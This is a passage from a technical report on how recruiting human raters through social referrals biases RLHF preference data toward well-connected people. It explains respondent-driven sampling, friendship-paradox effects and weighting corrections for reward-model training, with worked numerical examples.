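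That pattern does not show that such people did the rating, because Elle compared existing models, mostly with data from 2024, and did not vary the raters. Part of a reward model's bias comes from the language model it starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted.

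To attribute a difference to recruitment, a developer would have to train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs of answers, changing only the mix of raters. One pair of models is not enough, because in the DICES tests, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary assignments disagreed with each other on 0.2% to 13% of decisions, depending on the design. A difference between referred and randomly chosen raters is evidence of a recruitment effect only if it is larger than the differences between several randomly chosen groups of the same size.

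### Where the skew cannot matter

The skew cannot affect training in which a program checks the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, so the search for a skew should start there.

The skew also cannot change the winner when nearly everyone agrees. In the 1,000-person example, recruitment along ties makes nobody more than three times as likely to take part as in a fair draw, so a minority of less than one in six can never become a majority of the raters, even if every member is well connected. Many comparisons have such wide agreement, such as those between a correct, helpful answer and a garbled one. The limit of three is the highest number of ties divided by the mean, so the guarantee is weaker in networks where a few people have far more ties than average.

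The bias can distort the size of a lead more easily than it can change the winner. Suppose 98% of less connected people and 96% of connected people prefer A. Support for A is 97.6% in the population and 96.8% among people reached along ties, a difference of less than one percentage point. But the score gap falls from 3.7 to 3.4, or about 51 leaderboard points, because the logarithm stretches differences near 100%. A leaderboard that often pairs very strong models with very weak ones could pick up some bias this way.

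The effect shrinks when human comparisons are only a small part of the data. If people reached along ties supplied 5% of the comparisons, and AI judges supplied the rest and matched the population's 46% support for A, overall support would be 46.6%. That is a shift of about 4 leaderboard points. But if a developer trained the AI judges on that 5%, the judges could repeat the raters' 58% across all the other comparisons. Human comparisons can also be a small share of the total but most of the evidence on a particular subject. A company that uses people only to judge tone, and programs for everything else, would still be exposed to any skew in what those people think a kind answer sounds like.

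## Recruiting by referral so that the bias can be measured

A company that needs English-speaking adults to compare chatbot answers has little reason to recruit by referral. It can draw people at random from a list of everyone eligible, which statisticians call a sampling frame, or it can hire through a panel or a labelling platform. Meta hired this way for its Community Alignment data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on that dataset, reports that a labelling platform hired the 3,603 people in five countries who gave preferences, at $28 to $90 an hour. (The 15,000 people recruited through YouGov presumably answered a separate survey for the same project.)

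Referral is worth considering when there is no list and the panels have too few members, as with speakers of a small language, specialists in a narrow field or recent migrants. Researchers have used it to reach jazz musicians and unregulated workers, and *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data* (2026) applies it to Venezuelans around Santiago, Chile. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) recruited most of its 170 annotators, who labelled Icelandic blog comments, by advertising in Facebook groups. More than two-fifths of the annotators had a master's degree or a PhD. Such advertisements cost little but leave no record of who heard about the work from whom.

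A referral sample usually gives less precise estimates than a random sample of the same size, sometimes several times less precise, so anyone with a full list of the population should sample from it at random. Gile and Handcock (2018) point out in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, a critical assessment of the main referral method, that an organiser who could choose the first participants at random would not need referrals, only more first participants.

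### From snowball sampling to respondent-driven sampling

In a snowball sample, the first participants bring in or name a second wave, the second wave brings in a third, and so on. In 1961, Leo Goodman gave the method a mathematical form that allowed each person's chance of selection to be calculated. In practice, organisers nearly always start with whoever is easy to find, which makes those chances impossible to calculate.

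Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to get around this problem. It also starts with convenient people, known as seeds, but each participant receives only a few invitations, reports how many eligible people they know, and is paid for taking part and for each successful recruit. Limiting invitations produces long recruitment chains, which make the sample depend less on the seeds. The organiser uses each participant's reported number of contacts, called their degree, to estimate how over-represented they are, and corrects for this by weighting them by the inverse of their degree. *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Khabbazian, Hanlon and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 460 studies in over 69 countries had used the method. Most of what researchers know about it comes from health surveys of people who inject drugs, sex workers and men who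 have sex with men. No AI developer appears to have published preference data collected this way.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 500 raters who speak a language that no panel covers.

1. Choose six to ten seeds who differ in whatever might divide the community, such as region, age and occupation. Seeds are the only participants whom nobody referred, so a group with no seed and few outside contacts may never receive an invitation. Gile and Handcock advise studying these divisions before recruitment starts.
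2. Give each participant two or three invitations, each with a code that works once. This stops any one person from filling the project with friends. The fee should be the same for every eligible recruit, so that a participant gains nothing by favouring people who are likely to earn a lot.
3. When people join, ask how many eligible people they know who might have invited them. In a chain, any eligible person could have ended up holding an invitation, so the answer should include contacts who have not taken part. Without this number, the organiser cannot measure the friendship paradox in the sample.
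4. Record the code, and so the recruiter, of every participant. The organiser can then compare the chains that grew from different seeds. If raters descended from a seed in the capital still prefer different answers from those descended from a rural seed, the chains have not yet mixed.
5. Run at least five or six waves, since early waves resemble the seeds. Ten seeds who each start a chain with two recruits per person give waves of 20, 40, 80 and 160. With the seeds, that makes 310 people, and the fifth wave completes the 500.
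6. Cap the number of ratings per person. In the Icelandic project, the mean was 113.7 annotations and the median 27.5, so the less active half of the annotators supplied at most 12% of the data. A cap keeps unequal effort from adding to unequal chances of selection.
7. Fix the stopping rule in advance, such as 500 raters and at least five waves, with a deadline for invitations already sent. Otherwise the organiser could stop when the results look good. Closing the project at the 500th arrival would also favour people who respond fast, and on Mechanical Turk early arrivals tended to have more ties.

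Each person should take part only once. When Gile and Handcock simulated samples in which people could join repeatedly, the estimates varied far more and kept much more of the seeds' bias, because referral chains could circulate among the same few people.

Gile and Handcock also suggest asking participants, when they collect their referral fees, how they chose whom to invite and whether those people would have invited them in return. The answers show whether the assumptions behind any later correction are reasonable.

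This design does not work with unlimited paid referral. Under a limit as high as Mercor's, 100 credited recruits in 30 days, five people could fill all 500 places in a single wave, and the sample would consist of their contacts. A reward that grows with the recruit's earnings also encourages referrers to choose people they expect to earn more. A link on a public page can reach anyone, so the number of people who could have invited a given rater is no longer well defined. A developer can still use raters recruited this way but cannot calculate how likely each was to be included.

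### Why long chains forget their seeds

A single invitation follows a random walk if each person who receives it passes it to one of their contacts at random and all contacts are mutual.

Suppose that the chance of finding the invitation with any given person is already proportional to that person's degree. For someone with d ties, the chance is d divided by the total number of tie ends in the network. That person passes the invitation along any particular tie with a chance of 1/d, so the chance that it travels along that tie in that direction is

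(d/total ends) × (1/d) = 1/(total ends)

The d cancels out, so every tie is equally likely to carry the invitation. A person with 30 ties can receive it along any of them, so their chance of holding it next is 30/(total ends), the same as before, which means that chances proportional to degree stay proportional to degree after each referral.

From any other starting point, the chances move towards this pattern if a path of ties links everybody and the network contains a triangle of mutual contacts. The star of five people has no triangle, and an invitation there alternates forever between the centre and the outer people. It still spends half its time at the centre, which has half of the tie ends.

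How quickly the seeds' influence on a referral chain fades depends on who knows whom. In the population of 800 people with 5 ties and 200 with 30, ties formed at random would include about 2,400 between the two groups. If there are only 1,200, a contact of someone with 30 ties also has 30 ties 80% of the time, while a contact of someone with 5 ties has 30 ties 30% of the time. If x is the share of people with 30 ties in one wave, their share in the next is 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. The share approaches 60%, which is this group's share of all tie ends, and each wave halves the remaining distance.

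The table tracks the share of connected people for three choices of seeds when each participant invites contacts at random. The last column shows what happens if everyone invites all their contacts instead. It assumes a much larger population with the same mix, so that chains rarely meet.

| Wave | Seeds all connected | Seeds all less connected | Seeds chosen at random | Seeds chosen at random, everyone invites all contacts |
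|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 45% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 53% | 55% | 77% |
| 6 | 61% | 59% | 59% | 78% |

Giving each participant two invitations instead of one does not change the first three columns, because both go to contacts chosen at random. It only makes the results vary more from one project to the next.

By the sixth wave, the choice of seeds hardly affects who is recruited. But the share of well-connected people has settled at 60%, though they are only 20% of the population. Long chains replace a bias from the choice of seeds, which nobody can calculate, with one that can be calculated from each person's degree. Only later weighting can remove this second bias.

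The seeds affect a project's full sample for longer than the sixth row suggests, because that sample also includes the earlier waves. Gile and Handcock add that each individual's chance of being recruited, as opposed to each group's, would take many more waves to settle than real studies run. This is less of a problem for a developer who wants to know the share of people preferring A, because that mostly requires the groups to mix.

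### Does the over-representation keep growing?

Referrals tend to lead to better-connected people, because friends have more friends than average. Roga (2026), in *Friendship paradox disappears under degree biased network sampling*, proves that this growth from wave to wave has a limit. If people enter the sample in proportion to their degree, a participant's expected degree equals the expected average degree of that participant's contacts.

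In the example, connected people's contacts have 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 ties on average, and less connected people's contacts have 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5. When connected people are 60% of the sample, the average over everyone's contacts is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 20, which is also the mean degree of the participants themselves. Another wave leaves it at 20. The paradox has disappeared only in the sense that participants and their contacts have the same mean degree, which is still twice the population's mean of 10.

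Roga checked the result by simulating random walks on three networks: a random network of 1,000 people, a karate club with 34 members, and a set of 4,039 Facebook users with 88,234 ties. In each, the average difference between a person's degree and that of their contacts settled at zero. In the large networks, this happened before the walk had explored the whole network.

The study of Honduran villages seems to contradict this. Ghasemian and Christakis compared a random villager's number of friends with that of people one to six steps away, and found that the gap kept widening with distance. The results differ because their main formula gives equal weight to every possible route of a given length through the network. A route that reaches a person with 30 friends can continue in 30 ways, and one that reaches a person with 5 friends in only 5, so more routes pass through popular people. In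 Roga's random walk, each person passes on one invitation, however many friends they have.

The last column of the table counts every route. Connected people reach 75% by the second wave instead of 50%, and eventually level off at 78% instead of 60%. (Ghasemian and Christakis also give a "local" version in which the rise is much steeper, but part of that comes from the formula, which divides by the number of a person's friends even when it is adding up friends of friends. In a ring where everyone has two friends, it would give a figure of 4 at the second step.)

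Which of the two calculations applies to recruitment depends on the rules of the scheme. Giving each person the same small number of invitations keeps the sample close to Roga's result. If everybody forwards the link to their whole address book, the sample is closer to the Honduran calculation, and the usual correction, which assumes that selection is proportional to degree, would be too weak.

### How referral designs fail in simulations

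Real recruitment is messier than a random walk. Gile and Handcock tested how much this matters by simulating 1,000 networks for each set of conditions. Each network normally had 1,000 people with an average of 7 ties each, and a fifth of the people had some trait. They called the trait infection because they modelled their simulations on an American HIV study, but in human feedback it could be a preference for blunt answers. Participants recruited up to two contacts each until the sample reached 500. Gile and Handcock then used inverse-degree weights to estimate the share of people with the trait, and compared the estimate with the true 20%.

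When Gile and Handcock chose seeds without regard to the trait, the estimates were close to the truth on average, whether the sample grew from 20 seeds over four waves or from 6 seeds over six waves. When every seed had the trait, or none did, the estimates were biased towards the makeup of the seeds, but substantially less so in the six-wave design. This is the main argument for using few seeds and long chains. However, more seeds can cover more parts of the community, and Gile and Handcock do not claim that one number suits every study.

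Dropping the seeds and the first wave from the estimate removed nearly all the bias, but dropping the second wave as well created a bias in the opposite direction. If 20 seeds with the trait recruited only others with the trait, the seeds and first two waves would contain 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 of the 200 people with the trait, leaving at most 60 for the later waves.

#### Groups that keep to themselves

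Homophily harms the estimates more than any other feature of the network. In the standard simulations, about 55% of the ties of people with the trait were with others who had it, compared with about 76% in a second set. With unbiased seeds, the variance of the estimates was 3.5 times as high in the second set, so an organiser would need very roughly 3.5 times as many raters for the same precision. With biased seeds, the bias was also far greater in the second set.

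Variance rises because recruits from the same chain resemble each other. Khabbazian and colleagues cite a result by their co-author Karl Rohe that when the separation between groups passes a certain level, the variance falls more slowly than one divided by the sample size, so doubling the number of raters cuts the variance by less than half.

A developer can encourage referrals between groups. Khabbazian and colleagues give the example of a population split into East and West, where 90% of each person's friends live on the same side as that person. Ordinary referrals cross over 10% of the time. If each participant flips a coin to decide which side to invite someone from, referrals cross over 50% of the time. But half of the recruits then come from each side, even if the West has only a tenth of the people, so the developer has to know the true sizes of the two groups to combine the results.

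The coin also works only if the developer knows where the division lies. Khabbazian and colleagues therefore propose "anti-cluster" requests, which steer referrals towards people who do not all know each other. Ties between people with no friends in common are more likely to lead out of a close-knit group. The method did well in theory and in simulations, but its inventors said it needed more work before use in the field. In another method, by Ted Mouw and Ashton Verdery, participants list their contacts and the researchers choose whom to recruit from the combined list. This gives the researchers more control, but participants must hand over details of people who have not agreed to it.

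When two groups hardly know each other, Gile and Handcock recommend running a separate sample in each, or not using the method. For a language spoken in two countries, two projects would probably be better than one whose referrals rarely cross the border.

#### People who choose whom to invite

The random walk assumes that participants pick contacts at random. Gile and Handcock simulated participants who were 20% more likely to pick a contact with the trait, and this raised the estimates by about the same amount regardless of the seeds. In a large population with random ties, such a preference would raise a group's share of recruits from 20% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.80), or 23%. Inverse-degree weights can't correct this, because people with the trait have no more ties than anyone else.

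Some selection of this kind seems likely among raters. People may invite the friend who needs money, writes well or already enjoys using chatbots, and a taste for chatbots could easily affect which answers they prefer. When Cyprian Wejnert and Heckathorn recruited 159 students at a large university through emailed referrals, they found signs that students did not choose recruits at random. Some studies tell participants to invite "different types of people", which helps referral chains spread but makes the choice less random.

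An organiser who records the characteristics of both recruiters and recruits may be able to correct for part of the selection. *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data* proposes estimates for groups that recruit at different rates. Such methods can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

#### Invitations that would not be returned

One-way ties break the cancellation that makes selection proportional to degree. In a group of three people, suppose Ana would invite only Ben, Ben would be equally likely to invite Ana or Cleo, and Cleo would invite only Ana. Ben and Cleo can each be invited by only one person. Yet in the long run Ben holds the invitation 40% of the time and Cleo 20%, because Ana always invites Ben, while Ben invites Cleo only half of the time.

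The number of people who could have invited each rater is therefore a good measure of over-representation after one round of invitations, but it becomes less reliable as one-way chains get longer. It could be inaccurate for well-known specialists who would receive many invitations but send few. Asking recruits the follow-up question of whether they would have returned the invitation shows how common one-way ties are, but it does not supply the missing probabilities.

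#### Samples that use up the population

When a project hires most of a small population, connected people are only slightly over-represented, so the usual correction introduces an error. If all 1,000 people in the example joined, inverse-degree weights would reduce the connected people's share from its true value of 20% to 4%.

Gile and Handcock found the same problem in less extreme conditions. They kept the sample at 500 and made the population smaller, so the sample covered 50% to 95% of it. The estimates had almost no bias when people with the trait had as many ties as people without it. When people with the trait had three times as many ties and half of the population was sampled, even the highest estimate was more than 3 points below the true 20%. When 95% was sampled, every estimate was below 10%. A threefold difference is large, but real differences can be substantial. In a Tijuana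 study, men who injected drugs and tested negative for syphilis had about 1.7 times as many contacts as those who tested positive.

When the sample included a very large share of the population, its plain average was more accurate than the weighted estimate. So the developer needs at least a rough idea of how many people are eligible before deciding how to correct the data.

### Asking raters about the people they know

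A developer could ask each rater about other people instead of recruiting more raters. In *What Do Your Friends Think?*, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2018) study polls that ask people to estimate what share of the population holds a view. They assume that people will answer with the share among their own contacts. A developer could show a rater two answers and ask, "Of the people you know who speak this language, what share would prefer answer A?"

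Asking people about their acquaintances' preferences can be more precise than asking about their own, because each reply draws on many people's preferences. If preferences are unrelated to ties, and everyone knows their contacts' preferences exactly, the variance is that of an ordinary poll multiplied by the average of 1/degree among those asked. For randomly chosen people in the 1,000-person example, that average is 0.8/5 + 0.2/30, or one-sixth. For people reached along random ties, it is one-tenth. Asking 100 people reached through ties about their acquaintances would then be as precise as asking 1,000 random people about themselves.

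However, the friendship paradox biases the poll again if preferences depend on degree, because well-connected people appear among more people's acquaintances. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy show that when organisers sample respondents in proportion to degree, the bias equals the shift produced by recruiting raters along ties and asking for their own preferences. In the example with a 30-point gap between the groups, the poll would again put support for A at 58% instead of 46%.

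Inverse-degree weights would not fix this, because they adjust only for who answers the question, and this bias comes from whom the answers describe. Even a random sample of the population would report 58% on average if ties formed at random. A developer who had avoided the friendship paradox in recruitment could therefore bring it back through the wording of a question. Unbiased versions exist, but they require people to know how many contacts each of their friends has.

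Whether the gain in precision outweighs the bias depends on how many people are asked. With random ties and the 30-point gap, asking about acquaintances has a smaller typical error than an ordinary random poll only up to about 15 people. If the gap were 5 points, with 50% of connected people and 45% of the others preferring A, the bias would be 2 points and the method would be more accurate up to about 560 people. Above those numbers, the ordinary poll's random error is smaller than the bias.

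Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested their methods on five real networks: Facebook users, physicists who wrote papers together, and the Facebook pages of athletes, politicians and companies. They assigned opinions artificially, with a correlation between opinion and degree of −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and repeated each poll 600 times. With no correlation, asking well-connected people about their contacts was more accurate than ordinary polling at every sample size they tried. With a correlation, it was more accurate for samples of fewer than about 50, but a compromise method gave the best results. In that method, each randomly chosen person passes on an estimate made by one random friend.

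The simulation assumed that people knew all their friends' opinions, and this assumption is the least likely to hold for AI feedback. Friends may discuss how they intend to vote, but few people know which of two explanations of a tax form their colleagues would prefer, and many would probably guess from their own taste. Questions about broad habits, such as whether colleagues want short answers or complain that a chatbot flatters them, are more likely to get accurate answers. A developer could use these questions as a cheap early check on a community that is hard to reach, but should separately ask raters for their own choices, because weighting can correct only those answers.

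## Weighting ratings to undo the bias

An organiser can correct a skewed sample by giving some raters' choices more weight than others'. Each rater's weight should equal the influence they ought to have, divided by their chance of taking part. Recruitment determines that chance, but the developer has to decide how much influence each person ought to have.

### Whose preferences should count

Suppose all 200 connected people in the 1,000-person example use the chatbot, but only 400 of the 800 less connected people do. Suppose also that connected people use it three times as often as the other users. If the less connected people who use the chatbot have the same tastes as those who don't, support for answer A depends on the target population as follows.

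| Target population | Connected people's share | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 20% | 46% |
| The 600 users, counted equally | 33% | 50% |
| The 600 users, weighted by use | 60% | 58% |

Recruiting along ties also gives 58%. The match is a coincidence of these numbers, but a developer who never named a target could use it afterwards to defend a skewed sample.

The case for weighting ratings by use is that a chatbot exists to have good conversations, and active users have more conversations. An answer style that pleases someone who asks 30 questions a day improves far more conversations than one that pleases someone who asks one question a month. Active users may also know better which answers turn out to be useful. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly allow for giving some users' ratings more weight when a product has a particular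 purpose. For example, an assistant designed for guided practice could give more weight to students who like to be led by questions than to those who want brief answers.

But how much people use a chatbot depends partly on how well it already serves them. People who dislike its answers use it less, so weighting by use would reduce their influence and could drive them away. Non-users also have a stake in some of a chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it helps someone write a threatening letter. Even if use should count, social ties are a poor measure of it. A developer who wants to weight by use can take the figures from the product's logs instead of relying on the referral network.

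Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats the choice of whom to ask and whose preferences to give more weight as a question of both fairness and technique. For a general-purpose chatbot, counting each user equally seems a sensible default, with a separate check on what non-users think about safety.

Weighting a survey to match AI users gives considerably different weights from weighting it to match all adults. Zou argues that weighting a survey of AI users to match all adults would make it less accurate, because it would shift the sample towards the profile of people who don't use AI. No census of AI users exists, so Zou took the number of American adults in each combination of age and education and multiplied it by an estimated rate of AI use. The results gave the age and education mix that the weighted survey had to match.

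### Dividing by the number of ties

If a person's chance of joining is proportional to their degree, the correction is to divide by degree. Erik Volz and Douglas Heckathorn published the standard formula in 2008:

estimated share = (sum of x/d)/(sum of 1/d)

Here d is a rater's degree, and x is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over everyone in the sample.

Suppose 100 raters join through random ties in the example population. Sixty of them have 30 ties each, and 42 of these prefer A. The other 40 have 5 ties each, and 16 of these prefer A. The top of the formula is 42/30 + 16/5 = 4.6, and the bottom is 60/30 + 40/5 = 10. The estimate is 4.6/10, or 46%, which is the true figure for the population. A plain count gives 58%.

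Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends mostly on the 40 people with few ties. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size for these raters is 10²/(60/900 + 40/25) = 60, so the standard error is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for a random sample of 100.

Weighting is worth the loss of precision when it removes a 12-point bias, but not when connected people have nearly the same tastes as everyone else. For a choice that divides people roughly evenly, weighting 100 raters reduces the typical error only if the two groups' support for A differs by more than about 10 points. With 1,000 raters, the gap need only exceed about 3 points, because random error is smaller and bias makes up more of the total error.

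Weighting reduces precision more when degrees are more unequal. When raters join in proportion to degree, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by (mean degree × mean of 1/degree), with both means taken over the population. Among the connected workers on the 2015 map of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the mean degree was 7.6 and at least half had no more than 2 ties. The mean of 1/degree was therefore at least 0.25, so 100 raters reached along those ties would have an effective sample size of at most about 53.

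An organiser can limit this loss by capping the weights. In the example, a less connected rater counts six times as much as a connected one. Capping the ratio at three raises the effective sample size from 60 to 77, but moves the estimate from 46% to 50%. This brings back part of the bias, so the organiser should choose the cap before seeing which answer it favours.

#### Samples that mix referrals with open recruitment

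Most projects will recruit only some of their raters through ties, so dividing every rater's weight by degree would be a mistake. If 30% of the raters in the example came through random ties and the rest were a fair sample, 32% would be connected people and a plain count would show 49.6% support for A. Dividing every weight by degree would reduce connected people's share of the total weight to 7% and the estimate to 42%. The error would be slightly larger than before and in the opposite direction.

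The right divisor combines both ways of joining:

relative chance of joining = 0.7 + 0.3 × (degree/mean degree)

The formula gives 1.6 for a person with 30 ties and 0.85 for a person with 5. Dividing by these numbers restores the correct shares of 20% and 80% and gives an estimate of 46%. The formula also gives a weight to people with no ties, as long as open recruitment can reach them. It requires the population's mean degree, which the developer can estimate from the openly recruited raters.

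### When raters misreport their ties

Few people know exactly how many others could have invited them. The weights depend only on the ratios between people's answers, so these errors matter only if some groups misjudge the number more than others.

| What the 100 raters report | Estimated support for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports correctly | 46% |
| Everyone reports half of their ties | 46% |
| Connected people report 15 instead of 30 | 50% |
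| Connected people report 60 instead of 30 | 43% |
| Everyone reports the same number | 58% |

For instance, if connected people report 15, the formula gives (42/15 + 16/5)/(60/15 + 40/5) = 6/12, or 50%. The error removes a third of the correction and turns B's lead into a tie.

Miscounting ties changes a person's weight most when they have few. Someone with one tie who reports two loses half their weight, and if many people do this, the estimate can shift a lot. Someone with 100 ties who reports 120 had little weight to begin with. An organiser can therefore improve accuracy by asking people who report low numbers to name or count those contacts, rather than by checking high numbers.

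Lu, Bengtsson and colleagues (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method*, used a real network to simulate participants who forget contacts at random, neither inviting nor counting them. The estimates were off by at most about 3 points. The simulation didn't cover a group that systematically exaggerates how many contacts it has, which is more worrying for a project that recruits through professional networks.

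### Putting the weights into training

A reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the choices raters actually made. Ordinary training adds up one term per rating. To correct for both recruitment and effort, a developer can multiply each term by a weight:

loss = sum over all ratings of [1/(d × n)] × [−ln P(the answer the rater chose)]

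P is the Bradley–Terry probability, d is the rater's degree and n is the number of ratings the rater gave. Dividing by n makes each person's ratings add up to one vote before the degree correction. The developer would normally rescale the weights to average 1, which keeps the size of the training steps about the same.

Both divisions are necessary if connected people join more often and also supply more ratings each. The next table assumes that raters were recruited through random ties and that each connected person supplied three times as many ratings as each of the others.

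| Weight on each rating | Connected people's share | Support for A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82% | 65% | +0.60 |
| 1/n | 60% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 1/d | 43% | 53% | +0.11 |
| 1/(d × n) | 20% | 46% | −0.16 |

Only the last row puts B ahead, as in the population. The same weights work for direct preference optimization. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) writes that method's loss as an average of one term per comparison, so a developer can multiply each term by its weight.

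These weights recover the votes a fair sample would have cast, but a fair sample can still choose the wrong answer. In the earlier example of long, medium and short summaries, it chose medium, which had the lowest average score.

Weights could in principle fix this as well. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF can recover any chosen weighted average of people's preferences if the developer can set the weight of each person's labels separately. But the weights in the proof can vary from one comparison to the next and depend on what each person prefers. Dividing by degree gives a person the same weight on every question, so it corrects only for who joined.

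### Graph-Preference Learning

The one method designed for this problem comes from *Graph-Preference Learning: Debiasing Network-Sampled Human Feedback for Target Welfare Estimation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It starts from the premise that social, institutional, geographic or platform-based networks link the people who give feedback. The method uses information about these relationships to adjust how much each person's feedback counts, with the aim of representing a target population that the developer chooses.

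The method narrowed the performance differences between language groups and recovered the intended population's preferences more accurately in experiments. The public summary gives neither the weighting formula nor the size of the improvements, so it offers no basis for choosing this method over dividing by degree.

A developer would also need to examine the result for language groups more closely before relying on it. A smaller gap between language communities does not show that the friendship paradox caused the original gap, because some communities can be harder to reach for many reasons, such as internet access or where a company advertises. It also does not show that every group gained, because the gap also shrinks when the best-served group gets worse results.

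Data on who knows whom could have a practical advantage over reported degrees, because it can show that two raters belong to the same tight circle. But it is much more sensitive. Referral codes record one tie per recruit, so a project that has only those codes would have to ask raters about the rest.

### Corrections that need no network

#### Demographic weights

A developer with no record of social ties can still weight raters by characteristics such as age and education. The usual technique, raking, adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the population on all of them. Zou raked a survey of 1,999 AI users by age and education, which left an effective sample size of about 1,800. Raking by industry as well lowered it to about 1,300, still a smaller proportional loss than in the 100-rater example.

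Demographic weights remove friendship-paradox bias only to the extent that demographics explain the difference in taste between connected and less connected people. Suppose 60% of connected people and 35% of less connected people are under 40. People under 40 then make up 40% of the population and 50% of raters reached along random ties. Weighting by age brings their share of the ratings back to 40%, but connected people's share falls only from 60% to 57.6%. If connected people's tastes differ for reasons unrelated to age, support for A drops from 58% to 57.3%, which removes less than one point of the 12-point bias. If age fully explained the difference in taste, the same weights would remove all of the bias.

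The regression of choices on degree, with age and education included, shows which case applies.

#### Proportional answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which the chatbot gives each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Under ordinary training with nothing to keep the chatbot close to its earlier version, if one of two possible answers gets 51% of the votes, the chatbot gives that answer every time.

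The method works from pairwise votes without knowing who cast them. Suppose answer A beats B with 58% of votes, A beats C with 70% and B beats C with 60%. At most 42% of people can have B as their favourite, because the other 58% prefer A. Each answer's limit is its lowest vote share against any rival, so the limits are 58% for A, 42% for B and 30% for C. The chatbot then gives the answers in proportion to these limits, so it gives A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%.

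Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided how often the system recommended each group's favourite film by the group's size, and took the lowest ratio. This was 0 for ordinary RLHF, because it never recommended some groups' favourites, and 0.49 for the most proportional version of the new method. But people preferred that version's recommendations to randomly chosen films only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The trade-off was much smaller on a language model fine-tuned to answer in different styles, where the new method had a ratio of 0.50 and a win rate of 84.0%, compared with 0.38 and 84.8% for RLHF.

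The proportional method assumes that the comparisons come from the population it is meant to represent. If raters were recruited through social ties, it would give A 58% of the time instead of 46%, because it doesn't correct for the overrepresentation of people with more ties. This 12-point shift is still less severe than the effect on unrestrained RLHF, which would switch from always giving B to always giving A. A developer could correct the votes for recruitment first and then choose answers in proportion to the corrected votes.

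#### The chance of giving feedback

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, learns from feedback that people leave while using a product, such as clicks, copies and upvotes. People tend to respond when they feel strongly, so the method estimates the propensity, which is the probability that a user will give feedback on a particular answer, and uses it to reweight the data. It also corrects for mistaken clicks.

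Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 please the user and 200 don't. If users rate 2% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones, the company receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so 44% of the votes are positive. Dividing each count by its propensity (the probability that a user rates that kind of reply) gives 16/0.02 = 800 and 20/0.10 = 200, which restores the true 80%.

Wang and colleagues report gains on two safety tests, 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These tests concern harmful content, so they do not measure how well the method represents a population's tastes.

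Dividing by degree applies the same idea to joining a project instead of clicking a button. However, click propensities cover only people who already use the product. If the target is a wider public and word of mouth brought in too many well-connected users, correcting for clicks would leave that imbalance in place.

#### Collecting more ratings

Weighting makes a few people stand in for many, so it is sometimes better to collect feedback from more people in the underrepresented groups. Ding and colleagues propose a rule for spending a limited budget on human labels when AI models supply the rest. The rule prioritises questions where the AI label is probably wrong. It can also prioritise people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, or a group the developer has chosen.

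In their tests on synthetic users, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels. They also prove that a budget spent only to maximise average accuracy can serve one group badly even when the same budget could have served every group well. For a referral project, this suggests setting aside part of the budget for people with few ties, whose ratings would otherwise need large weights.

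### Do degree weights work in practice?

The mathematics guarantees a good result only if people join in proportion to their degree. This is hard to test because researchers normally use referral sampling on populations whose true characteristics nobody knows.

Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating referrals among 16,082 gay men on Qruiser, a Nordic web community, whose ages, home counties, civil status and professions they already knew from the site. When every assumption behind the formula held, the average of its estimates from samples of 500 was within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. But individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with about 2 for random samples of the same size, so their variance was roughly five times as large.

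The formula failed badly when one group was less willing to join. If older men refused half of their invitations and younger men refused none, the estimated share of older men was wrong by more than 30 percentage points. Halving the older men's chance of joining would by itself cause an error of only about 14 points. The rest presumably arose because older men tended to know other older men, so each refusal also lost the project the older recruits who would have followed.

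Referral projects for AI raters could easily have this problem, since a busy surgeon is more likely to ignore a link than a student looking for work. Degree weights can't correct it, because refusing an invitation doesn't change how many people someone knows. Lu and colleagues recommend asking participants about the makeup of their contacts and comparing that with who joined. If raters report that 40% of their eligible contacts are over 50, but only 15% of recruits are, the organiser knows that something other than degree affected who joined.

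#### A real sample of students

In 2008, Cyprian Wejnert used online referrals to recruit 378 of about 11,500 available students at a large American university. Berchenko, Rosenblatt and Frost (2018), in *Modeling and Analyzing Respondent-Driven Sampling as a Counting Process*, compared the number of ties each student reported with Facebook friendships at the same university. The raw sample contained too many well-connected students, as the friendship paradox predicts. But weighting each student by the inverse of their number of ties overcorrected. The weighted sample had too many students with few ties and was further from the Facebook data than the raw sample.

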